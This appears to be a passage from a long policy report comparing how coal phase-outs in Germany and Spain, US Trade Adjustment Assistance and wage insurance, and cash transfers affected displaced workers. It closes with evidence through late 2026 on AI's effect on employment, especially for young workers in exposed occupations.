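| 2015 | 3 | 9,600 | 6 | 7,251 |

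The decline was fast at first. More than half of the jobs disappeared between 1957 and 1970, although output fell by only about a quarter. If each miner had kept producing the same amount, the fall in output would have eliminated roughly 150,000 of the 355,000 jobs lost. The rest disappeared because mines needed far fewer people to dig a ton of coal. But miners who left in the 1960s had a better chance of finding other work than those who left later, because German unemployment rose sharply after the 1973 oil crisis.

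Germany cut mining jobs much more slowly than Britain after 1980. It cut 30 percent of its remaining jobs in the next ten years and 69 percent in twenty. Britain, which closed its pits without a settlement, cut about 96 percent in fourteen years.

### High unemployment, but not among miners

Unemployment in the Ruhr still reached 15.1 percent in 1987–88, compared with 8.4 percent in West Germany as a whole, and Umweltbundesamt attributes the gap to the loss of mining jobs. By 1990 the region had 7 percent fewer people in work than in 1964, while West Germany had 11 percent more. In September 2015 unemployment in the Ruhr was 11.5 percent, about three points above the national rate.

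These figures do not contradict the claim that no miner went straight onto unemployment benefits. A miner who retires at 50 does not count as unemployed, but the mine no longer hires a school-leaver to replace him. The shops and suppliers that relied on mining also lose business. Much of the harm therefore probably fell on people who had never worked in a mine. Similarly, when German factories installed robots, the harm fell on the young people they stopped hiring.

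The new service jobs also paid most people far less than mining had. Umweltbundesamt's figures put disposable income in 2014 at €19,395 per person in the Ruhr and €21,117 nationally, a gap of 8 percent. They don't support the claim in Regions Beyond Coal's *just transition for regions and generations* that the average income in the Ruhr is level with the German average.

New universities were the most visible part of the effort to replace coal. The state parliament voted in 1961 to found the Ruhr's first university, in Bochum, and teaching began in 1965. Dortmund followed in 1968, and by 2015 the region had 22 universities, colleges and research institutes. They have more than 260,000 students, although over a quarter attend a distance-learning university and may live elsewhere.

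Between 1980 and 2015, the share of the Ruhr's workers with a degree rose from 3.9 to 12 percent, close to the 13.4 percent average in the surrounding state. In Bottrop, one of the last mining towns, the share was only 7.3 percent. The south of the region, which got universities in the 1960s, is doing much better than the north. But the south also lost its mines first, when jobs were easier to find, so the universities may be only part of the reason.

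### What the slow decline cost

By about 2008 the German government was giving the coal industry €2.5 billion in subsidies, according to ENN's *The Afterlife of German Coal Mining*. The industry then employed 32,800 people. If the subsidy figure is annual, as it appears to be, the government was spending about €76,000 per worker, probably more than most miners earned. The net cost was lower because the government would otherwise have paid many of these workers benefits.

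Critics also argue that protecting coal delayed the arrival of new industries. Until the late 1980s, most public programs tried and failed to make coal and steel competitive again. Furnaro and colleagues write that these policies prevented a transition and left large public debts. Mining companies also refused to sell their unused land to other businesses, which made it harder for new employers to move in.

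This criticism applies more to how governments used the time than to the slow pace. They could have paid miners to retire gradually while also making land available and trying to attract other industries. Umweltbundesamt credits the policy with avoiding much of the social damage seen in British mining areas, but recommends developing other industries earlier.

Germany is now also closing its coal-fired power stations, under a law passed in 2020. Although the country is used to negotiating closures, some workers have lost income. Triantafyllou (2026), in *Earnings lost in the green transition*, found that the policy reduced affected workers' annual earnings by 8.6 percent and their days in employment by 5.4 percent. Almost all of the loss fell on workers in electricity generation, not mining.

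### Spain's agreement of 2018

Spain's coal industry was already tiny when it reached a settlement. It had employed close to 100,000 people in the mid-twentieth century but fewer than 1,700 in 2017. The mines depended on subsidies, and the European Union had made further aid conditional on closing the uncompetitive ones.

A Socialist government took office in June 2018 and spent six weeks negotiating with mining companies, unions and provincial governments. In October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019, mostly in the provinces of Asturias, León and Teruel. The terms included:

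- Early retirement for miners who were over 48 or had 25 years' service.
- For younger miners, €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for each year of service, and retraining for work in green industries. Someone with ten years' service would get €10,000 and nearly a year's pay.
- Money for new businesses, economic development and environmental restoration in mining municipalities.

The government promised €250 million for the affected areas between 2019 and 2027. That is about €149,000 for each of the 1,677 people due to lose their jobs, though much of the money was for their communities. Union and company negotiators told researchers they had wanted the mines to close later, but they trusted the minister because she had been open about the date.

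The prime minister called an election for April 2019, three months after the agreement became law. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, by Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, tests how voters responded to the agreement. It compares 108 municipalities with or near closing mines to 416 others in the same three provinces, in that election and four earlier ones. The Socialists' share of the vote rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities than in the others. The gap between the two groups had been steady before 2019, which makes it less likely that the mining areas were already moving toward the Socialists.

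The result is surprising because governing parties usually lose votes where jobs disappear. The comparison municipalities had neither a closure nor an agreement, so the 1.8 points combine the effects of the closures and the agreement. If the Socialists would have lost votes from the closures alone, the agreement must have won them more than 1.8 points. However, the researchers could not rule out other local differences, such as heavier campaign spending in the mining areas.

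The gain was no larger in municipalities where more miners lived, so payments to individual miners probably weren't the main reason. Bolet and colleagues think the promised investment and the unions' support mattered more. The unions held local meetings to explain the deal, and their representatives endorsed the Socialists shortly before the vote.

The gain was also larger in Asturias, where 31 percent of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20 percent did. This is weak evidence for the unions' influence, because three provinces can differ in many other ways.

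People voted before the mines were due to close and before most of the money was due to arrive, so the study measures how they responded to a promise. Coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 percent in 2018 to 2.8 percent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. Those figures don't show whether the younger miners found work or new employers came to the mining towns. The spending period runs through 2027, so it is too early to make a final judgment on the investment.

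### Early retirement and mortality

Both settlements relied on early retirement, which can be harmful even though it seems kind to people who have spent decades in a hard job. The best evidence of harm comes from Austria, where a steel crisis in the 1980s led the government to help older workers in the worst-hit regions.

From June 1988, people aged 50 or over in 28 regions could claim unemployment benefits for 209 weeks, up from 52 or less. They qualified if they had worked for at least 15 of the previous 25 years. By combining these benefits with other programs, men could stop working for good at 55 and women at 50, three years earlier than similar people elsewhere. The program ended in August 1993.

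In *Fatal Attraction*, Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues (2019) followed 358,694 men and 162,979 women who met the work requirement. They excluded steelworkers, who had a separate program in every region. They compared people in the eligible regions with people elsewhere, and checked that death rates in the two sets of regions were similar among those born too early or too late to benefit.

This design avoids a common problem in research on retirement. People in poor health tend to retire early, so early retirees would die younger even if retirement did them no harm. Here, the difference in retirement came from where people worked and when they were born.

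Eligible men left work about 5.5 months earlier, or 0.46 years, and their chance of dying before age 73 rose by 0.67 percentage points. If the program affected mortality only by making people leave work sooner, the effect of a full year is:

*0.67 ÷ 0.46 = about 1.5 percentage points*

Among 1,000 men who each retired a year earlier, around 15 more would die before age 73. That is an increase of 5.5 percent, since about 27 percent of the men in the comparison regions died before that age. The researchers found no clear effect on women, who left work 8.5 months earlier.

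The increase was statistically significant for blue-collar men but not for white-collar men, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the two groups differed. NBER's *Early Retirement and Mortality Rates of Blue-Collar Men* (2018) summarizes an earlier version of the study, which estimated an increase of 1.91 points for blue-collar men and 1.85 points for all men. The later version lowered the estimate for all men to 1.47 points. The clearest difference was that early retirement was more harmful for men who had previously taken sick leave than for men who had not. That is worrying for miners, many of whom have poor health.

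Lost income doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Benefits replaced most of the lost earnings, and men's total income between the ages of 50 and 73 fell by only about 1 percent. But their income dipped between 53 and 58, around the ages when the extra deaths rose fastest, so a temporary shortage of money may have contributed.

Changes in how men lived may have mattered more. Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2014) traced 78 percent of the extra deaths among men to heart disease, heavy drinking and vehicle injuries in *Fatal Attraction*, an early version that covered only blue-collar workers. They found that early retirement was harmful only when men had lost their jobs involuntarily. The 2019 version found similar harm whether or not a man's employer had closed, so it isn't clear that having a choice protects people.

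Studies in other countries have had mixed results. Research in Norway and among Swedish local government workers found no effect on mortality, while Dutch civil servants who retired early were less likely to die in the next five years. These workers may have had healthier or more comfortable lives than the Austrians who left work early. In the United States, men's deaths rise by 2 percent in the month they turn 62, when they can first claim a public pension.

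The Austrian result suggests that a pension doesn't fully replace a job, and that a settlement should help older miners who want to keep working. But it doesn't show that miners would have been better off without early retirement. Mining is unusually dangerous, so leaving it early may prevent some deaths. The study also compares retiring earlier with retiring later, whereas many miners would otherwise have been laid off, which can shorten lives too. The program moved retirement by at most a few years, so it would also be a mistake to multiply the estimate by fifteen for a miner who retires at 50 instead of 65.

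### Why unions could win these terms

German miners had a lot of leverage when the decline began. Most of them belonged to a union, and a long strike would have disrupted home heating, steelmaking and electricity generation, which all used their coal. The Ruhr also had half a million miners, so politicians of every party had a reason to listen to them. Umweltbundesamt writes that avoiding forced layoffs was meant to keep the region socially and politically stable.

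The ability to stop production was not enough to protect miners. British miners also had a large union in 1984, but their government had prepared to defeat them. German governments preferred to negotiate, and the unions already had a place in the institutions that made decisions about coal. This may explain why the unions could still win good terms in 2007, when there were far fewer miners and Germany could easily have imported more coal. Generous terms also cost less by then because fewer miners remained.

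Spanish miners had even less power to disrupt the economy. Bolet and colleagues say both the unions and the companies were in a weak bargaining position, because the mines were uncompetitive and the European Union wanted the subsidies to end. The unions could still offer their approval, which mattered in towns where people trusted them and where the Socialists wanted votes.

In both countries, the unions also bargained before their members lost their jobs, so Spanish miners knew what they would receive before the last shift. By contrast, Chinese workers in Liaoyang had to march in protest to recover wages and pensions they were already owed.

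## American aid for displaced workers: retraining, wage insurance and cash

German and Spanish coal miners negotiated terms before they lost their jobs, while Americans who lost factory jobs to imports had to apply for help afterward, mainly through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). American unions had used their leverage earlier, when the government wanted to cut tariffs. The head of the steelworkers' union proposed such a program in 1954. Aho and Bayard (1984), in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*, write that Congress created TAA in 1962 as part of a package to win labor's support for international trade talks.

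### Who qualified and who took part

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) describes how workers qualified for the program. Three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state career center could petition within a year of the layoffs. An investigator in Washington then decided whether the company had lost sales to imports or moved production abroad. From 2002, companies that supplied or bought from such firms could qualify too. Approval covered everyone the plant laid off during a period of up to three years.

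TAA paid for up to three years of training, at a median of $7,500 a year. People who stayed enrolled also received extended unemployment benefits, at a median of about $15,000 a year. The program covered 90 percent of the cost of job searches and moving, but these payments made up less than 0.1 percent of its spending.

Petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) filed between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, and the Department of Labor approved 63 percent of them. United Steelworkers' *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) reports that the program has served more than 5 million workers since 1974, but that is roughly how many qualified. Hyman cites an estimate that only 25 to 45 percent of workers offered the benefits used them.

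Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, 2024). The program was small because few people took part, not because it spent little on each. This helps explain why it contributed so little in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports.

The program began phasing out on July 1, 2022, under a 2015 law (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It still helps people who qualified earlier but does not admit new groups of workers. It had only 6,886 participants in fiscal 2023. Congress provided $50.3 million for 2026, and the Department of Labor has requested $28.8 million for 2027. In March 2026, House Democrats introduced the *TAA Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would restore the rules in force in June 2021. The bill was still in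 committee in September (LegiScan, 2026) and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### What retraining achieved

In Hyman's simple comparison, workers whose petitions had succeeded earned $964 less per year after the training period than workers whose petitions had failed. That comparison is misleading because petitions were more likely to succeed when imports had badly damaged the company, and workers at those companies may have had worse prospects to begin with.

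Hyman therefore used differences in how strict investigators were. The department assigned cases largely by who was available, so similar workers could get different decisions by luck. A petition's chance of approval was about 6 percentage points higher if its investigator's overall approval rate was 10 points higher. Hyman used earnings records to follow around 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia.

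Workers who trained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they did so. Ten years after the decision on their petition, they had nevertheless earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had been unlucky with their investigator. Most of this came from being in work more often. Approved workers were employed for an extra 0.64 quarters a year, and Hyman valued that time at what the denied workers earned, about $5,867 a quarter:

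*0.64 × $5,867 × 9 years = about $33,800*

This is roughly two-thirds of the $50,000. The rest came from higher pay.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The estimate averages everyone whose petition succeeded, including people who never enrolled. If 45 percent had enrolled, the gain per trainee would be an implausibly large $111,000 or so, more than four years of their former pay. Enrollment was probably higher in this sample because Hyman selected workers who were likely to train. He also reports an average gain of $10,256 a year after training, which would add up to about $92,000 over nine years. That total may differ from the cumulative estimate because his records cover more workers in the early years, when the gains were largest. The results apply mainly to borderline petitions, since even a strict investigator would approve an obvious case.

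By the tenth year, approved workers no longer earned more per year than the others. The gain faded only in states where training was relatively short, and Hyman suspects that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date. States with longer courses may differ in other ways, but the courses workers took make the explanation plausible. Between 2001 and 2007, many trained as office clerks and transcribing-machine operators, as well as medical assistants and nursing aides. Many people who had lost jobs making men's clothing trained as sewing machine operators.

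In counties with high unemployment, Trade Adjustment Assistance made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. These are large effects, given how few people left the areas that lost work to China. The earnings gains seem to have gone mostly to people who moved, although those people might have done better than their neighbors even without moving. If moving was part of why the program worked, the program helped workers more than it helped the towns they left.

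### Why other studies found less

A 2012 evaluation by Mathematica Policy Research compared people who enrolled in TAA with similar people on ordinary unemployment benefits and found that TAA had little effect on whether participants were working or studying. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites this evaluation and three earlier ones as proof that the program was ineffective, and urges Congress to let it expire.

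However, the people in the 2012 evaluation had lost their jobs just before the Great Recession, and many spent two or three years training. They then looked for work in a terrible job market, whereas the comparison group could start looking while employers were still hiring. The evaluation followed them for only four years. People who chose to enroll may also have had worse prospects in ways the researchers couldn't measure, a problem that Hyman's comparison of investigators avoids.

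Early studies of retraining in general found little or no benefit. A later review of 97 evaluations, which Hyman cites, found that programs often looked ineffective at first but had positive effects after a few years. The trainees Hyman studied also lost money before they gained it. Training tends to help older workers less, which is a serious limitation when a plant with a long-serving workforce closes.

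Training for particular industries or employers has a better record. In a 2022 review of randomized trials, the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues found substantial and lasting earnings gains from programs that screened applicants and prepared them for jobs in industries that were hiring. TAA mostly let workers choose their own courses, and fewer than 1 percent of participants trained on the job or as apprentices, so its results don't show what employer-based training could have done for displaced workers. But the programs in the review served low-wage workers who had passed the screening, and such programs need employers with vacancies. They might do less for a 55-year-old in a town where the main employer has just closed.

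### Wage insurance

TAA also had a wage insurance program for people aged 50 or over, who did not have to enroll in training. If a new job paid less than the old one and no more than $50,000 a year, the government paid half of the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each.

Suppose a 55-year-old who earned $50,000 finds a job that pays $40,000. Wage insurance pays her half of the $10,000 gap, or $5,000 a year, so her income is $45,000 for two years. She reaches the $10,000 limit on payments as the two years end, and her income then falls to $40,000.

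The two years begin when she finds a job or when her ordinary unemployment benefits run out (usually after 26 weeks), whichever comes first. If she takes a year to find work, she loses about six months of payments and receives $7,500. If her new job pays only $25,000, half the gap is $12,500 a year, and she reaches the limit in less than ten months.

Hyman and colleagues studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 companies, and compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were slightly younger. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove this effect, the economists measured the change at age 50 among workers who could not get wage insurance because their TAA petitions had failed, and subtracted it. The table shows the results two years after the layoff, in percentage points.

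| Change at age 50 | Petition approved | Petition denied | Estimated effect of wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | +8.8 | −7.7 | +16.5 |
| Earnings as a share of former pay | +7.0 | −7.1 | +14.1 |

Nearly half of the estimated effect on employment comes from the drop among denied workers at age 50, so the estimate depends on whether approved workers would have had the same drop without wage insurance. To check, the economists looked at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but the wage insurance rules stay the same. Employment among approved workers fell at 55 by about as much as it had among denied workers at 50, which supports the method.

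Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. This effect disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned $18,260 more in total, excluding the insurance payments. This was an increase of about 27 percent over the $68,630 that workers just under 50 had earned. About two-thirds of the increase came from a greater chance of being employed. Eligible workers spent nearly four fewer months without a job, but they were no more likely to find one eventually, change industry or move.

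The program seems to have saved the government money. Hyman and colleagues estimate that extra taxes and lower spending on unemployment benefits were worth $10,818 per eligible worker. The average payment was probably about $2,970, because many eligible people never claimed, and administration cost about $149:

*$10,818 − $2,970 − $149 = about $7,700 saved per eligible worker*

By comparison, they calculate that TAA's training produced $2.70 in benefits for each dollar of net public cost. That is better than most adult training programs, but unlike wage insurance, the training did not pay for itself. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) used data from Virginia to suggest that the two may have had more similar effects on workers in the long run. The 2024 study, however, concludes that their earlier method of comparing broad age groups understates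 the benefits of wage insurance.

A national program might work less well. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same economists, says that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy. Subsidized workers might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have gotten. Earlier programs in Canada and Germany had modest or unclear effects, perhaps because their rules were stricter. Canadians had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and Germans had to apply before they started work.

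Wage insurance also does little for workers' bargaining power. In theory, it gets people back to work partly by making them more willing to accept a low offer, but recipients' first new jobs did not pay less, probably because employers make better offers to people who have been out of work for less time. This is a reason to provide help quickly. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) includes speed among the principles it recommends for helping workers displaced by AI.

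### Cash and voting

Neither study of TAA measured whether the people it helped kept voting. The closest evidence on money and turnout comes from western North Carolina, where the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing the profits among all adult members of the tribe, regardless of employment or income. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the payments raised household income by about $4,700 a year, or 20 to 25 percent.

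By chance, researchers had been following 1,420 local children, about a quarter of them American Indian, and their parents since 1993. Akee and colleagues matched the families to public voting records and compared the turnout of American Indian parents before and after the payments began with that of other local parents, who received nothing. The payments had no effect on the parents' turnout, whether they had been poor or comfortable before, and the estimate is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

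None of the children had been old enough to vote before the casino opened, so the researchers compared age groups instead. The youngest were 13 when the payments began and the oldest 17, so the youngest spent four more years of childhood in a household with extra money. If extra money in childhood raises turnout, the turnout of younger children relative to older ones should be higher among American Indians than among their neighbors.

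Among all families, the estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant. Among children from the poorer half of families, the extra years of payments raised turnout by about 8 to 20 percentage points, a large increase given that only about 22 percent of American Indian parents in the community had voted. Akee and colleagues think the money may have helped children finish high school on time and develop social skills. The tribe also saved the children's own payments until they turned 18, so the younger ones probably received more money when they reached voting age. The published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), reaches the same conclusions about parents and children.

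These results don't show what would happen if cash replaced work. About 85 percent of the American Indian mothers already had full-time jobs, and $4,700 a year was too little for a family to live on. A payment that didn't raise turnout among people with jobs might still prevent a drop among people who had lost theirs. The study also covers only state and federal elections. Members may have become more involved in tribal elections, since the tribal government paid the money and they might have held it responsible for any cut.

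Other evidence suggests that adults' turnout doesn't depend much on income alone. Akee and colleagues cite a study of Spain's national lottery, which found that areas with winners became more supportive of the governing party but did not vote in greater numbers. Chinese imports cut American household incomes without lowering turnout. If adults stop voting because they think politicians can't help them, a monthly payment may not bring them back, though it might make their children more likely to vote.

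### Aid and anger over trade

*Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three goals for TAA: easing workers' transition, compensating them, and reducing "political pressure for protectionism". There is some evidence that TAA did reduce this pressure. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit found that voters punished the sitting president more for local jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost in other ways. Between 2000 and 2004, this effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for TAA.

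The comparison can't prove that aid calmed voters, because places where workers or unions successfully petition for help may differ from places where nobody applies. But it is consistent with evidence from Spain, where the governing party gained votes in mining areas after promising compensation and investment. In both cases, voters may have responded to official recognition of their losses as well as to the money, since many would never receive any.

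TAA was far too small to prevent a broader reaction against trade, whatever it did for the president in 2004. In 1962 the government offered TAA to win unions' support for tariff cuts. By 2022 it was no longer negotiating large tariff cuts and needed that support less, which may be one reason Congress let the program lapse.

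## AI and jobs up to the end of 2026

Trade Adjustment Assistance would not help most people who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence, even if Congress revived it, because it covered only jobs lost to imports or moved abroad. So far there has been no surge in such AI job losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs thinks the wave is only delayed and expects American employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year.

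AI improved quickly over the same period. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), which introduced the measure, reported a success rate of 2.5 percent for the best system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its AI agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23 percent in March.

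A client who gets good work 41 percent of the time still needs someone to check all of it. The best systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 systems on questions that are easy for people. The top five got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right consistently, including on close variants of the same question. This unreliability may be one reason employers have not replaced more people.

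### What the official figures show

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force had shrunk by about 178,000 people in a month and by a million in a year.

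A low unemployment rate hid large job losses in the British coalfields and in Chinese industrial cities. The economist Guy Berger thinks the same isn't happening in the United States. Berger (2026) notes in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that 80.7 percent of people of prime working age had a job, the same as in October. If many of them were giving up on work, that share should be falling. But prime working age normally means 25 to 54, so the figure leaves out most people who are just starting their careers.

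A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment had grown by 4.4 million (described in Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). There were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million there would have been if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. The researchers say that most of the missing workers were never hired in the first place.

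They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only five months before April 2023, and few companies could have reorganized their offices around it by then. At least the beginning of the decline therefore probably had other causes.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

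The most detailed evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of these companies, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could speed up, then divided them into five groups.

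Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. It grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 89 percent of its starting level, when keeping pace would have put it at 110 percent:

*0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81*

That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Across all ages, employment at these companies grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers see no sign of widespread displacement.

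The shortfall came from reduced hiring. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Many of the young people affected seem to have found other work, as happened when German factories installed robots. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at the ADP companies fell by only 2 percent because less exposed occupations were growing.

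The effect of AI on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to classify occupations by type of use. Employment fell among young workers in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. It was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, though newer data on Claude's use showed a less consistent pattern. Base pay did not clearly change in response to AI.

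These patterns do not prove that AI caused the shortfall. The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using companies with records back to 2018. Each row adjusts for a different way the occupations might differ.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
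| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The last two results are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half. Perhaps companies cut back on hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be especially good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

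More and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. That gap had closed by November 2022, so the later one isn't simply a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their results descriptive. Earlier versions of their work emphasized estimates that adjusted for what was happening at each company. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that those estimates have become more sensitive to the details of the method.

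### Why other studies find little effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school. They looked at June, July and August 2026 because new graduates start looking for work then, and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They also thought 2026 might be the first year when enough companies used AI for an effect to appear.

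Unemployment among these graduates did not jump compared with the previous four summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. When the economists also counted people who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one, the unemployment rate was nearly two points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026.

The two studies measure different things. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but ended up managing a restaurant counts as employed in the household survey but isn't among the programmers in the payroll data. If young people are settling for other jobs, unemployment can stay low while employment in exposed occupations falls. They may still lose out, because the first job often determines what experience someone gets.

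The companies in the payroll study also aren't typical, because they tend to be large and employ a disproportionate number of people in exposed occupations. The shortfall among young workers is larger in their records than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the gap. The household survey, by contrast, could miss a modest rise in unemployment because it reaches few recent graduates in any month.

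Studies of the whole economy would have trouble detecting a problem confined to young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the payroll sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even if none of those affected had found other work, a 19 percent shortfall would have reduced total employment by only about 1 percent:

*0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 = 0.011*

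Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The evidence is consistent with AI having a small effect, mainly on people entering office work, but also with a decline in graduate hiring that has little to do with AI.

### Labor's share of income

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

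This measure of the labor share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, so AI may not explain its latest decline. Prices also rose faster than wages in the past year, 3.7 percent compared with 3 percent, according to Rainey. If AI were replacing enough workers to lower the national figure, employment or pay should have fallen noticeably in exposed occupations. The payroll data show no such fall except among young workers, who earn a small part of all wages.

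AI could also be lowering labor's share of income through a boom in data centers and chips. The income figure includes profits and an allowance for equipment wearing out. The boom increases both, which lowers labor's share even if nobody loses a job. Workers would then be getting a smaller part of a larger total, which doesn't mean they have become less valuable to employers.

### Is AI like the shock from Chinese imports?

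EIG's comparison of AI with Chinese imports is the most developed case for optimism. EIG counts workers as highly exposed to China if Chinese imports rose by at least 15 percentage points as a share of their industry's output between 1991 and 2007. The increase in footwear was 77 points. About 6 million people worked in highly exposed industries, while 82 percent of American workers were in industries with no increase.

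Nobody knows how much of a job must be exposed to AI before the worker is at risk, so EIG tries several cutoffs. Less than 1 percent of workers are in occupations where AI could help with at least 90 percent of the tasks, and 27 percent are in occupations where it could help with at least half. The table uses the broader group.

| | Highly exposed to Chinese imports | Highly exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
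| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High school education or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure in the ten most exposed commuting zones, compared with average | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

EIG argues that better-educated and better-paid people recover more easily from losing a job. In industries hit by Chinese competition, low-paid workers lost about 1.2 years' worth of earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Educated people are more willing to move, and employers in more industries can use their skills. Job losses should also be easier to absorb when they are scattered than when they are concentrated. Layoffs and closures already eliminate around 30 million American jobs a year, and most people who lose those jobs find new ones. EIG concludes that AI threatens the kinds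 of people and places that got through the China shock fairly well.

The first row of the table, however, compares two different things. A furniture worker whose customers switched to Chinese suppliers had clearly lost business, but an accountant whose tasks take half as long may get more clients. *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a similar argument from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. AI can now do parts of medical imaging, yet the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in a decade. On the other hand, the exposure ratings come from human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4, so they may leave out tasks that AI has since learned to do.

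EIG considers the possibility that AI will displace people much faster than imports did, because an employer could install an AI agent in an afternoon, whereas Chinese companies had to build factories and find customers. But it argues that replacing millions of people would require an enormous number of chips and data centers, which take years to build and already face local opposition. This is a reason to expect a slower shock, but the number of data centers isn't a firm limit, because the same equipment can do more as AI improves.

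It also considers what would happen if most of the exposed 27 percent lost their jobs. It argues that the central bank could then help more than it did with the China shock, because cutting interest rates works better against a national slump than a local one. Rapid economic growth would also create other jobs. Lower interest rates can keep people spending, but they do not give an employer a reason to choose a person over cheaper software. They would help displaced office workers only if there were other work for them to do.

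That weakens the argument that education will protect workers. Well-paid factory workers recovered from Chinese competition because most industries were unaffected and some of them needed those workers' skills. If AI can do a furniture company's accounting, it can also do a hospital's, so a displaced accountant could not escape by changing industries. The resilience of educated workers in earlier shocks would then be a poor guide to how they would fare with AI.

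There would still be work that AI affects less. At the broadest cutoff, 73 percent of workers are in occupations where AI could speed up fewer than half of the tasks. But Gardels warns in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* that much of this work, such as cleaning, child care and security, pays badly because many people can do it. Displaced office workers applying for these jobs would push pay down further. Displacement might then lead to lower wages rather than higher unemployment, as it did for many British miners who found new work.

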